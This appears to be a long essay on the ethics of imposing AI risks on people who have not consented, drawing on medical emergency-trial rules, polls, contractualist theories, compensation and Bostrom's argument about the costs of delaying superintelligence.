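Some philosophers have tried to keep a role for consent by changing how much power it gives each person. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compares what patients and citizens have to decide. Patients mostly share their doctors' aim of health and rely on risk figures from controlled trials, so they mainly have to decide whether the risk is worth taking, which they can judge best themselves. Citizens also dispute what a technology is for and how experts have estimated its dangers. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, complained that the masts served only luxury. Asveld concludes that technology needs a wider debate than medicine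 does, but that each individual's judgement should carry less weight.

The case for a wider debate applies well to AI, because people dispute its purposes at least as much as those of phone masts. The case for giving individuals less weight depends partly on experts being better at estimating risk. This reason for deferring to experts is weaker when AI specialists and skilled forecasters give such different estimates of the chance of catastrophe, though their disagreement does not entitle every citizen to a veto.

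The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius argued in 2008 that a person's power over a decision should match what they have at stake. Someone whose house stands in the path of a new railway would have far more say than someone who dislikes the noise. This principle would help an applicant like Mary Louis, who had a home at stake and whom the landlord could easily have consulted.

Giving people power in proportion to their stake helps less when many people each face a tiny chance of serious harm. Suppose an AI agent could conceivably shut down a hospital. If a person's stake is the worst that could happen to them, every possible patient has a veto and the dilemma returns. If it is the harm multiplied by its probability, each patient's stake is negligible and none has any real power, though some may die.

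Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, is an extreme case of the problem of public consent. If a government sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, it affects everyone on Earth. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong accepts that nobody could collect explicit consent from all those people, let alone from those not yet born. But he thinks the demand for explicit consent comes from a particular ideal of democracy, in which people take part directly in decisions that affect them. Someone who prefers representative democracy may be satisfied if elected politicians decide.

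Wong also distinguishes whether an institution had the right to make a decision from whether it was right to impose the risk on a particular person. A parliament might legitimately approve an AI system and still owe an explanation to somebody the system injures. His argument helps answer the first question, but it does not restore anyone's right to refuse, and a broader definition of consent cannot do so either. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue more directly that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and that others may override it. On that view, something other than consent has to justify the risk.

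### Going ahead without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, even though there is a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first. Sam Altman was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, and in Häggström's view he had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. GPT-5 has since come out without any such disaster, and later models have overtaken it, but the argument is about permission, so it applies equally to them.

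Häggström accepts Hansson's dilemma and concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit AI, but he denies that this entitles the companies to proceed. Even if AI causes no catastrophe, he expects it to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks that imposing these changes without clear democratic consent is on its face an injustice to everyone. The remedy would be elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, but in August 2025 he saw no sign of either.

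The car and the internet also changed how most people live, and nobody voted on either. If transforming society without a vote is always unjust, much of modern history was unjust. Häggström's complaint is more convincing about AI because the developers themselves predict the upheaval, so they can't claim they didn't foresee it, and because some of the outcomes he fears would be irreversible. Voters who saw the death toll from cars could demand seat belts, but they could not correct a mistake with AI that killed them or permanently removed their control. The complaint therefore depends on how likely such outcomes are. A later section discusses what probability would be tolerable.

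Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, directs the same complaint at governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused them of letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop racing, but that if one company stopped alone, rivals would overtake it and investors would remove its chief executive.

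The comparison to Russian roulette fits AI tenant screening poorly, and people who doubt that AI could overpower humanity will reject it altogether. Russell's point about responsibility is more widely useful. If competition prevents companies from holding back, their own caution cannot replace a public decision, which only governments have the authority to make.

### Tacit and hypothetical consent

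If individuals can't consent explicitly, perhaps they have consented tacitly, meaning that others can infer their agreement from what they do. John Locke thought that people accept a government's authority when they live in its territory and use its roads. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, point out that Locke also assumed they could leave. David Hume mocked that assumption in 1748. He compared the poor labourer, who supposedly consents by staying in his country, to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. Chung and Schiff find the same difficulty with automated tax filing and welfare systems, because people who need such services don't show their approval by using them.

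In a market version of tacit consent, people who accept the risks of driving and flying would presumably accept a new technology that was no more dangerous. Wong objects that this comparison requires a common measure of risk, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people's attitudes carry over from one activity to another and stay the same over time.

The hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots have, at most, accepted chatbots for themselves, which does not show that they accept AI in general. A man who asks ChatGPT for recipes has not shown that he would let a stranger's AI agent into his hospital's network, and he may never have heard that this could happen. He has no practical way to refuse, since an agent could reach him just as easily if he moved to another country. The argument from tacit consent also does not cover people who avoid AI,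 or small children, whose conduct is not evidence of either consent or refusal.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that reasonable people would give under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone asks them. Doctors rely on something similar when they stop an unconscious stranger's bleeding. Because nobody has to actually agree, hypothetical consent can include children, foreigners and people who do not exist yet. It also avoids the problem of ignorance, since the philosopher assumes that everyone knows the relevant facts.

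However, it gives none of these people any power to refuse. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Wong notes that if an arrangement is acceptable because it is fair, its fairness can justify it and consent becomes redundant. In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, Keren similarly concludes that what the public would decide if it understood the science might be evidence about which policy is best, but does not have the authority of a real decision.

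The bleeding stranger is also an unusually easy case, because the treatment is for the stranger's own good and almost everyone would want it. With AI, a translator who has lost her work and a patient hoping for a new drug might disagree about how fast development should go, even if both are reasonable and well informed. Some contractualist theories of risk, which the next section discusses, are based on what people could reasonably reject and do not assume that anyone has agreed.

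### Representatives and collective authorisation

Representatives can actually consent or refuse on other people's behalf. Hollywood's screenwriters had some success with this in 2023. Their union struck for 148 days, partly over AI, and won an agreement that studios could not require writers to use AI and had to tell them when material was AI-generated. The union's negotiators knew the industry, and its members could refuse a bad offer by staying on strike.

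The writers could do this because they already had an organisation, a list of members and something the studios needed. Rejected housing applicants seldom have any of these, and a hospital's future patients can't form a union. The agreement also did nothing for people outside the union whom the studios' use of AI might affect, such as subtitle translators.

Collective authorisation, which is permission for a risk that a group gives through a political or representative procedure, covers more people and binds those who disagree. Van de Poel proposes it as part of a replacement for informed consent. Democratically legitimate bodies would approve the experiment, and the people exposed would have the right to be informed, to influence how it was run, and to withdraw. Since a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own convenience, he also calls for protecting the vulnerable, distributing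 hazards and benefits fairly, and compensating people for irreversible harm.

Most of van de Poel's scheme is sensible, but the right to withdraw is difficult. He objects to informed consent because it gives everybody a veto. His scheme has a similar problem when a risk covers a whole city, because a resident can withdraw only by leaving or by ending the risk for everyone. The right makes more sense where people can opt out of a system individually, as a tenant could by asking a human to review their application.

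Sweden has used collective authorisation for a very long-lasting risk. In 2020, the council of Östhammar, a municipality on the Baltic coast, voted to accept a permanent store for the country's spent nuclear fuel. The council had the legal right to refuse in all but exceptional circumstances, and it had years of technical studies to consult. The vote bound residents who opposed the store and, in effect, people who will live there thousands of years from now. Officials at least knew which council to ask, because the store would stay in one place.

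An AI agent has no such fixed location. OpenAI is an American company, and the children killed in Tumbler Ridge were in Canada, so even a unanimous Congress could not have consented on their behalf. Chung and Schiff describe this as a mismatch between AI's global reach and the territorial authority of most governments. An international agreement could reduce the mismatch, but most people would have only a remote influence on its terms. Children cannot vote anywhere, though their parents can vote with them in mind. Future people have no representative with a comparable duty.

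Voters also need to know what they are authorising. Americans can't judge the White House's tests of frontier models, for example, because the tests are unpublished. If the details are too dangerous to publish, an elected committee could examine them in private. This would tell the public less than publication would, but it would be better than trusting officials and companies alone.

Supporters of rapid development could reply that voters have already authorised it by electing governments that allow it. This is plausible if a legislature has considered the danger, debated a restriction and rejected it, but a legislature that has never considered the danger has only failed to forbid the development. An open decision, with published evidence and a date for reconsidering it, would come much closer to what Häggström wants. The people who lost the vote could still fairly ask why they should bear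 the risk.

### Emergency trials without individual consent

Since 1996, a US federal rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some emergency medical trials to enrol people without their agreement, under an exception from informed consent. Someone with a severe head injury, for example, may need treatment within minutes and be unable to speak. If trials could enrol only people who consented, researchers would struggle to learn which emergency treatments work.

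The exception applies only under strict conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. Researchers must need the trial to find out whether the treatment is safe and effective. The patients' condition must prevent them from consenting, there must be no time to get consent from a legal representative, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify future participants in advance. The trial must offer participants the prospect of direct benefit, and it must be impracticable without the exception.

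Researchers must also consult the communities where they will run the trial and publicise it before it starts and after it ends. They must tell the patient or a relative about the enrolment as soon as they can, so that the patient can leave the trial. An ethics board hears the community's views but makes the decision itself. Researchers registered only 41 randomised trials under the exception in its first 20 years.

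A recent trial at six American hospitals enrolled 2,365 people to compare ketamine with etomidate, two common sedatives that doctors give critically ill patients before inserting a breathing tube. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers prepared for it. They surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, held nine town halls with 156 people, and spoke in smaller groups to another 82, many of whom had experience of critical illness. Their social media advertisements had more than 1.2 million views, and a website explained how to get a bracelet that would keep the wearer out of the trial.

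About 96% of those surveyed agreed that the trial was important, and 92% either agreed with running it without consent or were indifferent. Counting indifference as acceptance overstates public support. The meetings led the researchers to rewrite documents for patients and change how they trained staff to approach families. Black participants urged them to work actively to earn trust, given the history of abusive research on Black Americans. The changes improved how the researchers treated people, but there is no sign that the public changed the drug comparison itself.

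According to the review *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, regulators had never clearly defined the purpose of consultation, and researchers had supplied their own. Some saw it as a way to build trust, and others thought it would deter projects that the public was likely to dislike.

An earlier trial shows how few participants the publicity may reach. It tested whether giving plasma to badly bleeding patients in air ambulances would save lives. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues later interviewed 93 patients and relatives for *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (2020). None remembered hearing about the trial beforehand, and none had known that they could opt out. Eight said that they would have opted out if they had known.

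Most of the others were content, and 90% were glad that they or their relative had taken part. But their approval depended partly on the result. Before the interviewer mentioned that the plasma had reduced deaths, 82% approved of using the exception for this trial. When the interviewer asked them to imagine that the plasma had made no difference or done harm, only 72% approved. The survey also covered fewer than half of the enrolments at one hospital system, and only nine relatives of patients who had died took part. Campwala and colleagues found no clear difference between those nine and the other relatives, but nine people are too few to rule one out.

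### The conditions AI deployment would fail

Suppose an AI agent brought down an uninvolved hospital's network. As in an emergency trial, the company running the agent could not have obtained the patients' consent in time. But the case does not meet the conditions that make such a trial worth running. The patients had no urgent problem that the agent was meant to solve, and the company could probably have done the task another way.

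Above all, the agent's work offered the patients no prospect of direct benefit. In research ethics, a direct benefit is one that participants get from the treatment they receive, not from the knowledge the study produces. A developer could not meet this condition by predicting, even correctly, that AI will one day cure diseases. The patients would need to have stood to gain from this particular use of the agent.

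Some uses of AI would come closer to meeting the conditions. A driverless car with a lower crash rate than human drivers gives the pedestrians it puts at risk a real prospect of safer streets. An AI system that sends ambulances to emergencies might also meet most of the conditions. Tenant screening generally would not, because its main purpose is to protect the landlord.

AI companies could still adopt parts of the procedure. The ketamine researchers spent an average of 139 staff hours and about $18,800 per site on consultation and publicity, a trivial sum for a large developer. Before a city's landlords started using a screening system, its maker could ask local tenants which errors worried them and how they would want to appeal. Consultation about a general-purpose agent would be much harder to organise, because the people it might affect are harder to locate than the ketamine patients,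 whose likely locations the researchers could map.

### Public buy-in and opinion polls

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. The signatories, who included Hinton and Russell, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". The statement did not define buy-in or specify which public had to give it.

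The institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI if it were proved safe and controllable and people who would never accept it, and the two groups would disagree once a developer produced convincing proof of safety.

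Other polls from 2025 asked different questions. The Pew Research Center asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Someone could consistently be excited about AI in daily life, want safety rules and oppose superintelligence, so none of these figures is a general measure of consent to AI.

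A poll is not consent, however well it is worded. A patient who consents to an operation authorises the surgeon to act, but a poll respondent only reports an opinion. The 2,000 people in a sample, like the MS patients in the preference survey, have no authority to accept a risk for anyone else. Pollsters do not usually explain the risks in depth before asking, and the company can carry on even if respondents say no. For the same reasons, a poll with 80% in favour of superintelligence would not give a developer permission to build it.

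Polls can still show a government that it is taking risks most voters dislike. The political scientist James Fishkin has tried to make them more informative with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, questions experts and discusses the issue before answering. This removes much of their ignorance, but the participants still cannot bind anyone. A legislature could give them some power, for instance by promising to vote on their recommendations about AI.

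## Justifying a risk to people who have not agreed to it

Someone who loses a vote on AI still has to live with the risk, and may want a reason to accept it that does not depend on their consent. Hypothetical consent cannot provide one, because it gives nobody the power to refuse. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several other justifications, which lead to different conclusions about the same risk.

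Suppose ten million people use an AI agent that saves each of them $200 a year. Another 100 million people do not use it, but its mistakes give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, so about 100 die annually. Each death counts as a loss of $10 million, which means that an average person would want about $10 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death, not that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. The agent's yearly benefit is $2 billion, and the expected yearly loss is $1 billion, or $10 for each non-user.

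### Adding up benefits and harms

The simplest approach is to add up everyone's expected benefits and harms and accept the risk if the benefits are larger. The invented agent passes this test because its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by $1 billion.

The best argument for this approach is that it works over many decisions. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a region that expects 400 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. With so many accidents, luck mostly evens out, so making seat belts compulsory will actually save about 100 lives a year.

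The main objection is that adding up ignores who gains and who loses. The invented agent would pass just as easily if the whole $2 billion went to one man. Hansson also imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, while releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to the repairman. That is debatable when about ten neighbours would die instead, but most people would at least want the repairman to volunteer.

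A drug regulator also adds up benefits and harms, but mostly within one group of patients, each of whom can still refuse the drug. People who don't use the AI agent are outside the group it serves, and they can't refuse the risk it poses to them.

### Each person's prospects

Contractualism, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's theory, does not allow this kind of adding up. It holds that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and it compares individual people's complaints one at a time, so a million people's mild headaches cannot outweigh one person's death.

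Contractualists disagree about when to compare the complaints. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view through a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless officials produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
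- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom officials can already identify from their genes.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He starts with a single child, Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to her on average (0.999 × 10) and Vaccine 1 only 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so officials who chose Vaccine 2 could tell each family that they had done what was best for its child. Officials who chose Vaccine 3 could not say that to the families of the 1,000 children it was bound to fail.

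Natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug, resembles Vaccine 2 because each suitable patient has better prospects with it than without it. The invented agent does not make everyone better off, because each user gains $200 but each non-user's prospects worsen by $10. To offset that loss, each non-user would have to gain at least $10, perhaps through lower prices or a payment from the company. Paying every non-user $10 would cost $1 billion, or $100 per user, which would still leave users $100 ahead. Non-users' prospects would then be no worse than without the agent, but about 100 non-users would still die every year.

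Requiring that nobody lose is stricter than ex ante contractualism. When people's interests conflict, its supporters compare the strongest complaint on each side. A user who would lose $200 under a ban has a stronger complaint than a non-user who bears a $10 risk, so supporters could allow the agent even without the payment. A non-user could still object if the company could easily have made the agent safer or paid non-users for the risk.

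Rüger's main criticism is that ex ante contractualism gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at all the others, which will disfigure 25 people and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at it (about 9.62, against 9.52). Under ex ante contractualism, you should then let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable, and it is hard to disagree.

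A developer might have a reason to avoid finding out whom its system would harm. If it tested a tenant-screening system properly, it might find that the software nearly always rejects people with housing vouchers, and those people would have a strong complaint. If it never ran the test, each applicant would seem to face only a small risk. Frick's view allows officials to leave victims unidentified only if finding them would cost more than officials could reasonably be expected to spend. A regulator that relied on ex ante reasoning would therefore need to require developers to run inexpensive tests.

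### The person who ends up worst off

Ex post contractualists consider how people will end up. On this view, officials who know that somebody will die should give that person's complaint its full weight, even if they can't yet say who it will be. They should therefore choose Vaccine 1, because a paralysed leg is a smaller burden than death. The invented agent fails this test badly, because losing $200 a year is trivial compared with losing one's life.

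The best argument for this view is that someone will almost certainly die. If 100 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death over a year, the chance that they all survive it is practically zero. Telling a dead woman's family that her risk was small does not reduce their loss.

But the view seems to forbid too much. Planes occasionally drop parts on people who never fly, and road traffic kills people who never drive. If one foreseeable death outweighed any number of smaller benefits, governments would have to ban both flying and driving. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford has objected that avoiding every remote risk to people who do not benefit would be extremely burdensome.

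Whether a death is foreseeable also depends on whose decision we examine. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) discusses whether designers should judge an artificial agent's choices one at a time, as an individual user would, or all together, as a manufacturer or regulator could. In the invented example, the product has ten million users and kills 100 non-users a year, or one for every 100,000 users. A user could reasonably expect never to kill anyone, but the developer knows that its product will kill people. Thoma argues that people who control many agents should aim for the best average outcome, since the results of so many choices are fairly predictable. An ex post contractualist could use the same predictability to argue that the developer shouldn't release the agent at all. On either view, the developer can't defend itself by pointing to each user's small contribution.

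### Half a dollar for a lost arm

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) tries to make the ex post view less restrictive by appealing to compensation. He also argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims should receive compensation for the harm they suffer, and not just a small payment for being exposed to the risk.

His main example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Jeb lives under a flight path along with about ten million other people who do not benefit from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of injury from falling debris. A piece of a plane hits Jeb in his field, and he loses his left arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Air travellers could promise $500,000 to everyone the debris injures, or they could pay all ten million people $0.50 in advance and give the injured nothing more. About ten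 people would be injured, so either scheme would cost around $5 million.

Beforehand, each person's chance of receiving $500,000 is also worth $0.50 on average. Someone who cares only about average outcomes has no reason to prefer either scheme, and would choose the advance payment if it rose to $1. So if only prospects matter, Jeb can't reasonably reject a scheme that gives him $1 in advance and nothing more when he loses an arm, a conclusion Endörfer calls callous.

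One possible reply from supporters of the ex ante view is that everybody has a duty to help an injured man, whatever they paid him beforehand. Endörfer responds with a dilemma. If the duty only requires people to stop the bleeding and drive Jeb to hospital, he ends up far worse off than he needed to be. If it requires them to restore his standard of living, ex post contractualists could rely on it too. Their view would then no longer prohibit air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

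Another reply is that most people are risk-averse and would rather be insured against losing an arm than receive fifty cents. This is a better reply than Endörfer allows, since risk aversion explains why people buy insurance even though insurers charge more than they expect to pay out. But a large enough advance payment would persuade a risk-averse person to give up the insurance, and Jeb would again have no claim after the accident. Endörfer gives the same answer to the suggestion that people would pay to avoid the fear of going uncompensated.

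A farmer who had knowingly sold his right to compensation would have a weaker complaint, though Endörfer thinks he would still have one. But nobody offered Jeb that choice. According to the ex ante argument, he is still bound by the bargain because a rational person would have accepted it.

If Jeb receives full compensation, his complaint no longer outweighs those of people who would lose air travel, and even an ex post contractualist can allow the planes to fly. The invented agent could be allowed for the same reason if it did less serious damage. Suppose it never killed anyone but gave each non-user a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10,000. The expected loss would still be $1 billion, spread among 100,000 victims, and users could compensate them all if each user paid $100.

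Endörfer does not think that paying for harm always makes it acceptable. For example, nobody may shoot at strangers' legs and then compensate them. Money also cannot compensate a person who has died, although it can help the family. Endörfer would ban a practice that will foreseeably kill people if others would lose only money or convenience by giving it up, and he suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over homes. The original version of the invented agent therefore still fails.

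Endörfer makes an exception when a ban would also lead to deaths. Ambulances that run red lights may occasionally kill someone, but more patients would die if they had to stop. Each possible victim then has an equally strong complaint, so it can be permissible to save the larger number. If the invented agent also prevented 150 deaths a year that nobody could prevent in a safer way, his theory could allow it. But saving $200 a year is closer to delivering cold medicine, which would not justify an ambulance running a red light.

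### Exchanging risks

People who share a road endanger one another to roughly the same extent. The legal scholar George Fletcher based a theory of liability on this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks, so neither should pay for a collision merely because their plane was involved. A pilot whose plane crashes into a house has exposed the people inside to a risk they did not impose in return, and should compensate them even if the pilot was careful.

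Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later called this approach Kantian, in contrast to the utilitarian approach of asking whether a risk was reasonable overall. Its appeal is that nobody has to put up with more danger from others than they create themselves. The invented agent clearly imposes a one-sided risk, so on Fletcher's theory its victims deserve compensation. But that risk alone does not show that the company should withdraw the agent.

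Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care about reciprocity as such. He argues that who could have avoided the risk and who benefited from it matter more. If a non-user could have blocked the agent by installing a free update and had ignored several reminders, the fact that the risk was one-sided would not settle who should pay. Reciprocity also has the odd consequence that if all 100 million non-users started using the agent, the risk would become mutual, even if the number of deaths went up.

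Hansson develops the idea of exchange into a broader test. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when overriding it is justified. He rejects allowing a risk whenever it brings a greater benefit to anyone, because that would let people endanger one person for another's gain. Allowing a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person exposed would again give everybody a veto over traffic, since other people's driving doesn't benefit them. He therefore lets people exchange risks, whether they impose the same risk on each other, as drivers do, or different ones. For example, you may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while a stranger lives near one that makes something you use.

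Such exchanges could still be very unfair. In a society where the upper class lived in safety and the lower class did all the dangerous work, the lower class might be only slightly better off than if they lived outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of sharing risks and benefits that leaves that person better off.

On this test, a non-user might have to accept the invented agent even though it leaves her with an expected loss of $10. She may drive a car that endangers the agent's users, and benefit from medicines and machines that put other people at risk. If the whole arrangement gives her a fair share of the gains, she can't demand that every product benefit her.

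Under Hansson's test, a company could defend almost any risk by pointing to electricity and antibiotics. To prevent this, a regulator could ask whether the system would be just as useful without this particular risk, and whether the losses from different products keep falling on the same people. An applicant like Mary Louis might get a poor score from a landlord's software, then from an employer's and then from a bank's, so her losses would not even out. Hansson's test is less precise than the others, and he calls it preliminary, but it comes closest to how people already live with traffic and pollution. It also requires a developer to explain why a particular person should bear the risk, whereas adding up benefits only shows that the risk is worthwhile for somebody.

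### Wronging people who are never harmed

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father complained to a reporter that the testers said the cars needed real-world experience, but that he did not want to be "their real-world mistake."

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that people can have a complaint about a risk even if it never harms them. They use the case of a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. If the gun doesn't fire, he has still wronged you, although you wake up unhurt and never find out.

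Philosophers explain the wrong of imposing such a risk in different ways. Aaron James thinks people have an interest in controlling the dangers they face. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's path, which leaves them fewer safe options even if they never step on a trap. Maheshwari and Nyholm think such explanations overlook the power that those who impose a risk have over those exposed to it. They compare the residents to a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind at any time. A company that can decide how much danger its neighbours live with, and doesn't have to answer to them, dominates them in a similar way.

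In the invented example, about 99,999,900 non-users survive each year. If every tiny risk wronged them, nobody could drive or light a fire without wronging thousands of people. The domination account avoids this implication because, on that account, people are wronged by unchecked power rather than by risk itself. A $10 payment would not remove the complaint, but a regulator might, if it could stop the agent and non-users could complain to it.

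That also shows that the account leaves out how much danger is acceptable. A government under proper democratic control could still allow far too much. And if the self-driving cars turned out safer than human drivers, the boy would face less risk with them on the road. His parents could welcome that and still object that nobody asked them.

### The deaths that delay causes

A government that keeps a useful AI system off the market needs to justify that decision too, because it affects people who never agreed to it. The discussion so far has covered only the decision to release a system. A woman whose cancer an AI system would have found in time did not consent to the delay, and she may never learn that the system existed.

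*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this objection using the history of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The article cites estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives a year. It also argues that officials have a reason to be too cautious, because a drug that injures patients makes the news, while the deaths of people waiting for a drug go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". A slow review of a general-purpose model could hold back medical research, hospital security and many other uses at once.

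The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the objection much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. Russell and others have compared building such AI to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He offers a simple calculation. Suppose people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, building it increases life expectancy when:

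(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%, still much higher than most people would call safe.

Besides proceeding now or never, Bostrom models waiting while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, because they can learn most once they have the actual system to study. He also warns that a pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

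Longer delays are under serious discussion. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and end nearly all deaths, about 600 million people would die because of the ten-year delay. Nobody knows whether either condition would hold, but an advocate of delay can't assume that waiting does no harm.

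The objection does not depend on superintelligence. Anyone who says AI companies must not impose risks without consent has to explain why governments may impose delay without consent.

### Replies to the objection from delay

Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with the visitor's organs. On this view, a developer whose agent shuts down a hospital's equipment kills the patients, while a regulator that delays the agent only fails to save other people whom the agent might have saved.

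A regulator that bans a medical AI system stops a willing company from helping willing patients, which is more than declining to help. It is like somebody who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. But if the lifeguard wanted to reach the water by driving through a crowd of sunbathers, most people would want the lifeguard stopped. The distinction between causing and allowing deaths is therefore a weak reason to ban an AI system that mainly endangers its own users, and a much stronger reason to ban one that endangers others.

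It also matters who would gain from an early launch. An old or seriously ill person may not live to see a safer version, whereas a ten-year-old could wait 20 years for one. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from launching early, and that many moral theories give extra weight to the worst-off. This is a serious objection to the assumption that caution protects the vulnerable.

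However, Bostrom's calculation assumes that everyone would receive the treatment. Suppose a farm labourer in a poor country had only a 1% chance of getting it and would otherwise live for 40 more years. Even if superintelligence went well, he could expect to live only about 54 more years, so the highest risk worth taking for him would be about 25%. If he had no chance of treatment, it would be zero. Bostrom leaves aside most questions about how countries and people would share the benefits, but an early launch could not be in everyone's interest unless those questions were answered.

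A third reply is that governments can end a delay, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. For a society, this is a strong reason to wait while researchers are still learning quickly, and it is why pausing is the better choice in some cases in Bostrom's own models. But for people who die during the delay, it is just as irreversible as a catastrophe. This argument therefore supports a delay with a clear purpose and an end date much better than an open-ended one.

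In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for a thousand-year life. Some might refuse because they don't believe the promise, but others may not want the bet. Häggström thinks most of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom does advise readers not to fixate on the numbers, and says other factors would matter to an overall judgement.

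A comparison with surgery illustrates Häggström's point. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could refuse the risk from a company's launch of superintelligence. The company would be like a surgeon who operated on everyone in the hospital because the average patient would probably live longer.

Patients waiting for a cure did not agree to wait, so other people's lack of consent can't by itself justify delay. But the patients' claim to help is weaker when that help endangers other people. Their claim also depends on what the system does. A government could release a program that reads scans while holding back an agent that moves through other organisations' networks. Separating the two is harder when one model does both jobs, though the developer may be able to limit what the model can access. Delaying the hypothetical agent would cost each user $200 a year and save about 100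 lives.

### When everyone could die at once

The invented agent kills about 100 people every year. A second system could give the same 100 million non-users the same one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying, but kill either all of them or none. Adding up benefits and harms gives the same answer for both systems, because the expected number of deaths is still 100. Looking at each person's prospects also gives the same answer, because each person's chance of dying is unchanged.

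Ex post contractualism may even be more lenient towards the second system, which would be strange for a theory whose main attraction is that it takes victims seriously. Endörfer gives a death its full weight only if someone is likely to die. The first system is practically certain to kill someone, but in any given year the second will almost certainly kill nobody, so an ex post contractualist may discount the danger it poses.

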